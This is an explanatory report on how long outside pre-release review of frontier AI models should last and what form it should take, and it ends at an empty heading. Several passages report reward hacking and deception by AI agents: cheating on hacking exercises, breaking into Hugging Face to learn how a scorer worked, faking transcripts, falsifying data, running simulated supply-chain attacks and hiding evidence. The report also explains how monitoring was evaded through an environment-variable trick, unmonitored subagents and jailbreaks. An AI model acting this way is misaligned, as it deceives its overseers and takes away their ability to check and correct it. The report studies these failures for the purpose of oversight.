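# How long outside review of AI models before release should last, and what form it should take

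## What is outside review of an AI model before release?

In an outside review, also called an external review, people who do not work for an AI model's developer examine the model or the developer's safety work. Reviewers mostly examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and check how well the developer has blocked those abilities. A model is released when people outside the developer can use it. If reviewers find a problem before then, the company can fix it before anyone exploits it.

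Much outside review depends on voluntary agreements, though legislators have started to write rules for parts of the process. The developer generally chooses its reviewers, decides what they may see and, after the review, whether to release the model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute judged the science too young for independent tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. In its view, the tests can give a snapshot of a model's abilities and weaknesses.

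### From training to release

Developers often train a language model in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's safety report on its 2023 model, describes these stages for the GPT series. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of internet text. Engineers then train it further, using human preferences between answers, to make it more useful and easier to control. Along the way they save versions of the model, called checkpoints, which may differ a good deal from the one the public gets. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which followed instructions but had minimal protections, with the launch version, which had gone through further safety work and in most cases behaved much more safely. Testers have reason to want both, the early version to see what the model can do and the launch version to see what ordinary users will get.

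The company's own staff do the main round of testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes two typical steps in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), its account of current practice. First, staff check whether the model crosses a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If it does, the company adds safeguards, measures that stop people from using the model's harmful abilities (commonly trained refusals and filters), and staff then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some checks now come before employees may use a model. For GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that could block internal use.

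Outsiders can enter at either step. According to the Forum, the developer chooses when they enter and how deep their review goes. For example, OpenAI gave outside assessors of its model o3 early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers to a questionnaire for AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI also wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside groups have tested its models in cybersecurity and biology, both with and without safeguards.

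Testers want the unprotected version for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. They rewrite prompts, give the model tools such as internet access, let it try repeatedly, or train it further on the task. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers learn little about how much virology knowledge it has, and somebody may later find a way past the refusals. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. It overlaps with elicitation, and the AI Security Institute counts breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods. But a team can find that a model is very capable without learning how hard its filters are to bypass.

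The findings then go back to the developer, who may retrain the model, add a filter or leave things as they are. *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times report (Murgia, 2023), describes this process for GPT-4. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found a place that could make the compound. OpenAI used the finding to keep such answers out of the public version. Lauren Kahn, who examined military uses, and other security testers saw the model's responses become considerably safer over the months they tested it, so at least some of the feedback had an effect before launch.

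The company can also limit what the public learns about a review. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. Its sample contract treats assessors' findings about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information.

After the review, the developer alone decides whether to release the model under the usual voluntary arrangement. Release often happens in stages. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then gave the model to a limited set of organizations and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside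 software developers were to get the model within days. "Before release" can therefore mean before selected partners get the model or before the public does.

### Who the reviewers are

Among private evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how far a model can act on its own, including in AI research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, including a few Chinese models that METR examined without their developers' involvement. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. SecureBio focuses on biological risk and has a test of practical virology knowledge that OpenAI has used. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors whatever their results, though some decline. METR accepts free access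 and usage from companies but not payment.

Developers also recruit individual specialists directly, and sometimes ask outsiders to check the company's methods without testing the model. OpenAI requested this kind of check for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had run costly experiments in retraining the model for harmful uses, and few groups outside the large companies could have repeated them. Outside assessors therefore spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response.

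The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that has built a large testing team since November 2023. It focuses on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour, effects on society and safeguards.

Its American counterpart sits in the Commerce Department and has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reported. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, and the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its job is to make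 voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks.

By May 2026 the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that in November 2026 the centre had a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research.

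### How the practice began

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began that month to recruit outside experts to probe it, eventually more than 50 of them. Their fields included nuclear risk, law and education, but most came from English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of people had probably skewed what they looked for. The Alignment Research Center, where METR started, ran a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so. METR's list dates the published report on GPT-4 and Claude to 17 March 2023, the month OpenAI launched GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that in 2024 the company worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers on GPT-4o, starting with early checkpoints. Government institutes became involved a little later than the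 first outside experts. Britain's started work in late 2023, and in August 2024 the American one signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. Under them, the American institute would receive major new models before and after public release and, in close collaboration with the British institute, suggest safety improvements to the companies.

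### Four quantities that people confuse

People who argue over how long a review lasted may have different things in mind:

- The access window is the calendar time between the reviewers first getting the model and its release.
- Testing time is the part of that window in which they actually work on the model.
- Expert-hours are testing time multiplied by the number of qualified people working.
- The added delay is the number of days by which release comes later than it would have without the review.

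In a hypothetical schedule, a developer gives an outside team access to a model 28 days before release, which includes 20 working days. The team spends two of those days getting the model to run on its systems and three checking results and writing to the developer. That leaves 15 days for testing, so four testers working eight hours a day provide 4 × 8 × 15 = 480 expert-hours. If the developer's own staff needed those four weeks to finish their tests and prepare the launch, the outside review does not delay the release.

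These figures can change independently. If only two testers are free, and only for the final week, the access window is still 28 days, but the expert-hours fall to 80. If the full team finds a way around a filter just before launch and the repair takes ten days, release is delayed by ten days and the window grows to 38 days, with hardly any more testing.

Outside experts had about six months to review GPT-4, but each spent only 10 to 40 hours on it, according to Murgia, who spoke to more than a dozen of them. For 50 people, that makes 500 to 2,000 hours in total. OpenAI named 13 fields of expertise, so an even split would have given each field roughly 40 to 150 hours, far fewer than the four hypothetical testers would work in three weeks.

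Expert-hours are an imperfect measure too, because automated tests can run overnight with nobody watching. The AI Security Institute also designs its experiments, has them approved and drafts the report before the model arrives, so none of that work falls inside the access window. Added delay is probably the hardest of the four measures for an outsider to establish, because it depends on when the company would otherwise have launched, a date it may never have announced. Astra's slower release followed the company's own judgement about the model, and it is not known how many days, if any, outside reviewers added.

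### Is time the right thing to argue about?

People disagree about how much time is enough, and evaluators complain of too little. The AI Security Institute called doing rigorous work on tight timelines a key challenge, particularly before release, and roughly estimated how long different depths of testing take. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report, but leave low confidence that they have found the most a model can do. Manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming take one to two weeks. A full effort, which may include studies of whether people perform a dangerous task better with the model's help, takes several weeks. The hypothetical 28 days would cover the lighter work but might not cover a full effort. These estimates date from before February 2025, and the institute offered them as an ideal still in progress.

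Developers have their own constraints. The Frontier Model Forum noted that replication and adversarial testing take a lot of time and computing, and that few organizations can do them rigorously and securely. The time companies have allowed varies from model to model. Reviewers could gain time without delaying the launch by doing most of their testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the final one. The British institute was considering this but could not yet say how similar the proxy must be, and reviewers may learn less from two months with the wrong checkpoint than from two weeks with the right one.

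The other dispute is whether the length of a review is the right thing to argue about. METR (2026), in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, drew on internal incidents that OpenAI had shared, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR worried that far fewer such incidents in later models could mean either that the models had become safer or that training had taught them to escape the monitoring. It thought reviewers could not tell which from a traditional evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. If that is right, doubling the time reviewers have without deepening their access would not answer the question.

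METR's argument concerns one kind of risk, a model that hides what it does. The case for more hours still holds when the question is whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, which testers can investigate from outside if they have the right version. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements to give METR, Apollo Research and two other groups deep access to its internal models and systems, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Longer placements inside the company (embedded assessment) are due to follow. OpenAI had been under political pressure after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

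Some of what reviewers want to know may emerge only after release. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested GPT-4 for its usefulness to criminals, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people use them in a real environment. She proposed a public ledger of incidents after launch, which no amount of pre-release access would replace.

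## How do outsiders test an unreleased model?

Before launch, a model has no ordinary users to observe, so reviewers set up situations and see what the model does in them. They mainly use four methods: automated tasks, expert attacks on the safeguards, trials with volunteers, and tests of how the model behaves when it could deceive someone or go beyond its instructions. The slow step differs by method, and reviewers can do only some of the slowest work before the model arrives.

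### Automated task suites

An automated suite is a set of tasks that a computer can give to a model and score without supervision. Reviewers choose a way someone could do harm, such as breaking into a company's network, and write tasks that need the same skills. They set a baseline by measuring how well people or older models do on those tasks. When the new model arrives, they connect it to the tools it needs, run the tasks several times and compare its scores with the baseline.

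The simplest tasks are written questions. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a language model marks the answers using a rubric that experts wrote, and AISI calibrates those marks against scores from human experts. Other tasks require the model being tested to act. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the tester hides a piece of text (the flag) in a computer system, and the model passes if it finds the text. A good score may reflect puzzle-solving more than real hacking ability, and the Frontier Model Forum expects outside reviewers to check for this.

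AISI has 95 short cyber tasks of this kind, at four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step intrusion on one range in 2 of 10 attempts, so a model can be good at the separate skills and still usually fail to combine them.

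Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, shows how long a test can take to build. AISI spent five months on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The model has to take administrative control of the research systems, and AISI planted no route for it to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported a median running time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

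At the median time and cost per run, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 185 hours in sequence and cost about $2,000. AISI could finish them in a day or two by running them in parallel. A test like this can therefore fit into a short access window, provided that somebody has already built it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had planned to use the range for several months. Now that a model solves it every time, AISI can't use the range in its present form to measure how much better the next model is, and has to start again on the slow work of building a test.

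A success like this is strong evidence that a model has the ability under the conditions of the test. But those conditions were fairly favorable to the attacker. Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a setup mistake let the models start closer to their target than intended. Results also depend on the choice of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a private evaluator's test on real software and hardware, in which the same model solved none of the challenges in the "Elite" category.

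Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. AISI found that measured ability changes when evaluators let a model use more computing. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to check how the model got its score by reading transcripts, the records of what it did at each step. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), far more than a person could read. AISI has released software that helps reviewers follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

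### Expert red-teaming of safeguards

To test safeguards, reviewers use the launch version or one close to it. They agree with the developer on what the model must never help with, and then look for ways to get that help anyway. They record what worked and how long it took. The developer then fixes the weaknesses they found, and the reviewers try again.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) organises such sessions in two ways. In scenario-based probing, an expert takes the known steps of a crime, for instance, and checks whether the model helps with each. In goal-based probing, the expert starts from an aim like "make a lot of money" and explores how far the model will go. Both depend on skilled people reacting to the model's answers. Preparation probably saves less time here than with automated tasks, because the testers are responding to one particular model's defences. AISI usually tries each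 scenario only once.

AISI also measures how long testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found some way past the protections of every system it had tested.

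Finding a bypass proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists, because the result depends on who looked and for how long. In the example above, a team with only four hours would have reported that the later model had no universal jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automates part of this search by generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

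Reviewers can also collect attacks that worked before and replay them on a new model, which is much quicker. The security company Gray Swan did this with 1,810 attacks on GPT-6 Astra. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that within 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% succeeded against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the collection dates from April 2026 or earlier, so we can learn little from it about attacks that people would invent specifically for Astra.

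### Trials with people

A model that answers virology questions well may still not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers test how much it helps with a human uplift study. They choose safe tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, give the model to some participants but not others, and compare how many in each group succeed. The most ambitious version in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) has novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model.

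In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a trial that ran from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone, and gave both groups laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

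This trial could not have fitted into a four-week access window, because the laboratory period alone was longer than that. Researchers also have to design the tasks, obtain safety approvals, find a laboratory and recruit people beforehand, then grade and analyse the work afterwards. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about half a year after the laboratory work ended, and by then developers had released newer models. Hiring more staff would help with the grading, but cells would not grow any faster, and novices would still need weeks to fail and try again.

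A smaller trial would not solve the problem either. At success rates of 5% to 7%, only four or five people in each group finished. With a quarter as many participants, the researchers could expect about one person per group to finish, and the result would depend almost entirely on luck. They could choose shorter and easier tasks, but those would be less like the activity people are worried about.

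In the AI Security Institute's more practical approach, researchers run human trials occasionally to learn what level of ability in a model should cause concern, then track that ability in new models with automated tests. This way, the trial is finished before the next model arrives. But automated scores may stop predicting how much a model helps people, especially if a new model explains things better or notices a user's mistakes. The institute said it is an open question how far its quicker tests can replace its slower ones.

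### Tests of behaviour

A model that can do something harmful may never do it unless asked, so tests of behaviour look for cases where it does so unasked. Reviewers simulate a situation that might prompt such behaviour, such as a very hard task with a forbidden shortcut, so that the model can take the shortcut without hurting anyone. They run the simulation hundreds of times, since the behaviour may be rare, and sort the transcripts by what the model did. Then they change one detail and repeat the runs to see whether that detail affects the behaviour.

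Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulated hacking exercise. In the scenario, earlier attempts at the problem had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers and websites, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The researchers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on, though the task did not call for one. Astra carried one out in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

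The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. OpenAI's safety report, published at the launch about three weeks before AISI's figures, gave earlier results from the same evaluation. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%), about thirty times less often, when they ruled it out more clearly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at that point, so the conditions may have changed before it reported 29.2%. All of these percentages come from a simulation, and none of them measures how often Astra misbehaves in general.

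It is also uncertain whether Astra would do the same to a real target. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it rightly believed that the targets were fake, the results would be much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. AISI had also seen agents take sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations while it was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs.

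Apollo Research had even less time with Astra. It tested for strategic deception for three days, and for two of those days it had fast access to a version with a readable chain of thought. In one exercise Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and because Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, wrote in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test.

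For this method, three days were enough to produce thousands of runs but not enough to interpret them. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 83 hours to read 500 transcripts. Software can pick out the suspicious ones, but someone still has to judge whether the model meant to deceive or made an ordinary mistake. Designing the right test situation is also slow. AISI modelled its simulation on attacks that AI agents had already made on real open-source projects, and it regards spotting failures that no earlier model has shown as an unsolved problem.

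### How far reviewers can see into the model

What reviewers can learn from any of these tests depends on what the developer lets them see and change. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three groups. With black-box access, reviewers can send requests and read the outputs, which may include the chain of thought. With grey-box access, they also get limited access to the model's internals and can train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and alter all the internals.

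The paper defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these with the information a developer shares and the time it allows. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What reviewers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Use checkpoints and a version without refusals, read the chain of thought, switch filters on and off | Broad topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
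| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model on their own data, see log-probabilities, change how it picks its words, see how filters respond | Detailed test methods, settings and tool configurations | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | See and alter internal states, train the model towards a target of their own, test the filters separately | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, exact filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

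The levels are the researchers' interpretation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it.

AL1 already lets reviewers do much more than the public can, but they still have to think of the right requests. No team can try more than a tiny fraction of what people might type, so the results depend a good deal on the reviewers' skill.

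AL2 gives outside testers more ways to find what they missed. They can train the model further on a dangerous subject, which can reveal knowledge that prompts did not. They can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each alternative as its next word, including those it did not produce.

AL3 would let reviewers look for signs of deception inside the model. Researchers can search its internal activity for patterns associated with lying, or disturb that activity and see whether a hidden ability appears. This could help with a model like Astra, which often suspects it is being tested, although the evidence so far comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They thought the large companies could offer AL2 immediately.

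### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders more access. A frontier model is extremely expensive to build, and each extra kind of access reveals something about how it works. An evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and white-box access might in the worst case help someone reconstruct the model. Evaluators who test filters closely end up with a list of weaknesses that criminals could use if it leaked. Some evaluators work for several competing companies and could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. The developer also has to find employees to set up and supervise the testing, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

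Most proposals keep the model on the developer's own computers. Evaluators can submit their analyses through a controlled interface and receive only the results, or they can work on site. The developer can issue temporary accounts, show each person only what their task requires, log everything they do and bind them with confidentiality agreements. To ease the staffing problem, Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards to shorten negotiations and one employee to look after the evaluators. More ambitious tools would let outsiders run calculations on private data without seeing it, but they are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models.

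Charnock and colleagues think that measures like these can probably deal with the risks, since other industries protect their secrets from inspectors in similar ways. This seems convincing for AL2, because companies have at times offered some of its features, such as log-probabilities and training on custom data. There is hardly any experience with AL3. Evaluators also have their own security problems. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had correctly named the organisation and inferred who one of its human operators was. When AISI described its security improvements that October, it said that work remained. A developer could reasonably want that work finished before giving evaluators more access.

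### How access can save time

Better access can partly make up for a short review, because some kinds of access let reviewers reach the same confidence with fewer runs. Log-probabilities are the clearest case. Suppose reviewers want to know how often a model would pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question about pathogens. Without log-probabilities, they have to ask many times and count. If the true rate is 50%, the margin of error after *n* attempts (at the usual 95% level) is about

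1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

A hundred attempts leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and narrowing it to one point takes about 9,600 attempts. With log-probabilities, reviewers can read off the probability of each option after asking once. This saves fewer attempts if the model reasons at length first, because its answer then depends on how the reasoning happened to go. Log-probabilities help much less with a task like Zero Energy, where a model takes thousands of small steps and can succeed in many ways.

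Reviewers can save time by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse questions. If the public version refuses nine questions in ten, they need about 1,000 attempts to collect 100 answers, instead of 100 attempts with the version that doesn't refuse. The version without refusals would also give them a fairer sample, since the questions the public version answers may well be the harmless ones.

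Reviewers can use the developer's own test results to decide which tests to run. Running each of AISI's 95 cyber tasks ten times, for example, takes 950 runs. If the developer's results show that only 20 of those tasks are in doubt, reviewers can run just those, which takes 200. The Frontier Model Forum noted that outsiders who repeat a company's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a danger threshold. This approach makes the review somewhat less independent, because reviewers are trusting the developer about the other 75 tasks unless they check a few at random.

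Deeper access can only partly make up for a shorter review, according to Charnock and colleagues. Reviewers need time to use that access, and hundreds of pages of test reports are of little use if they arrive two days before launch. More time can't always replace access either. Apollo wanted to know whether Astra was more aware of being tested than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not read Sol's chain of thought and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. Another month of running the same tests would not have made the comparison with Sol possible.

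## What can reviewers learn inside the company?

Developers use frontier models internally before anyone outside the company can. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, write the company's code, run its experiments and help train its next model, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version. The danger depends partly on what the company's agents can access, what software monitors them, and whether anyone reads its alerts. Reviewers who test a model through an interface see almost none of this.

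Outsiders can examine the company itself in three main ways. They can look for weaknesses in its own risk report, audit whether it follows its rules, or work inside the company with access like an employee's (an embedded assessment).

### Risk reports, audits and embedded work

In a risk report, a developer explains why it thinks a danger is low. An outside reviewer then checks whether the reasons are sound. METR has reviewed such reports for Anthropic several times since October 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two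 dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report on the risks of automating AI research.

This takes little of the developer's time and can expose weak reasoning, but the reviewer mostly has to trust what the company writes about its own systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' activity. Yet the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A reviewer who saw only the percentage would have had little reason to ask about those tests.

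In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed a rule, such as a law or the company's own safety policy. Illinois requires large developers to commission such an audit every year. Suppose a policy requires a biology test before each release. The auditor gets a list of releases, looks for a dated test result for each, and interviews whoever approved the launch. Testing the model would not reveal a skipped test, because skipping a test doesn't change how the model behaves. But a company can comply fully with a weak rule. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing without meaningful standards could become a box-ticking exercise. They want auditors to check the company's safety claims as well, and to compare its practices with the best in the industry.

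Embedded evaluators can combine evidence from the company's infrastructure, staff and documents. They can, for instance, send a harmless imitation of bad behaviour through the live monitoring system to see whether it raises an alarm. They can also ask the engineers who built the system what worries them, and read documents such as incident logs to find out how long earlier alarms went unanswered. If the policy requires someone to read every alarm within an hour but one went unanswered for a week, they can ask why. However, staff may watch what they say in front of outsiders, and live tests can disrupt real work.

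Embedded evaluators could also examine a model's training, during which some warning signs appear and later vanish. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Tracking such changes could help address METR's worry that training may only teach models to hide misbehaviour.

Working on site also helps keep the developer's secrets off the evaluator's network. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But evaluators on site may overhear things unrelated to the review.

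### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026, when David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its own agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses.

Anthropic's system monitored only activity it identified as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could escape monitoring by changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on), because its activity would then no longer count as Claude Code's. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A separate bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed this bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. Simple jailbreaks also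 reliably got past the monitors, even when Rein had warned them of the attack.

Testing through an interface would not have found the first two problems, because they were in the software around the model. But a gap in the monitoring does harm only if a model can exploit it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that Rein found the models of that spring "comically bad" at key parts of the process, and that they could not yet cause meaningful damage. By July a different company's agents had carried out a real attack over several days, so the reassurance may have gone out of date quickly.

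One person looking at part of one system for three weeks can't establish how many weaknesses remain. METR's public account does not mention a test of what happens after an alarm, when someone has to read it and act in time to prevent harm. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated its own human-review stage.

METR included the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four answered a detailed questionnaire about their models and monitoring, and METR could publish without their approval. METR concluded that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "minimal rogue deployment", in which they run without permission for purposes of their own. However, Anthropic was the only company where a METR evaluator had attacked the monitoring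 from inside.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the exercises cannot be solved that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

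OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate what the agents had done and why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood arrived on 29 July for two days, with seven agreed questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

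The agents had worked out how to get the right answers to the exercises by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on. Some agents also learned to fake their transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small trials.

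A review of OpenAI's next public model would probably have missed all this. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so no launch would have triggered a review of it. The behaviour also depended on many agents sharing one system, so a tester with a single copy of the model would not have seen it.

The visit grew from two days to six because OpenAI invited the researchers back twice in August. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI produced a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR says that both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. For example, it had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a large project and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The extra days helped, but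 they came with better data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to time alone.

If all three researchers worked eight hours on each of the six days, they had 144 expert-hours, not many more than the 120 or so in Rein's three weeks. They could not have read the whole record in that time. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each (roughly 750,000 words), a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300.

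So they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. One described an agent proposing a malicious change to someone else's code under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

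GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the reading, was also one of the models in the attack (about 5% of the agents). METR found no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed them. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody could have done the investigation in six days without AI help, so the short schedule made the findings less reliable as well as fewer.

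The researchers faced other limits. They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. The transcripts lacked nearly a tenth of the agents' message board activity. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had acknowledged that an investigation covering such matters could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

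### How long should evaluators stay?

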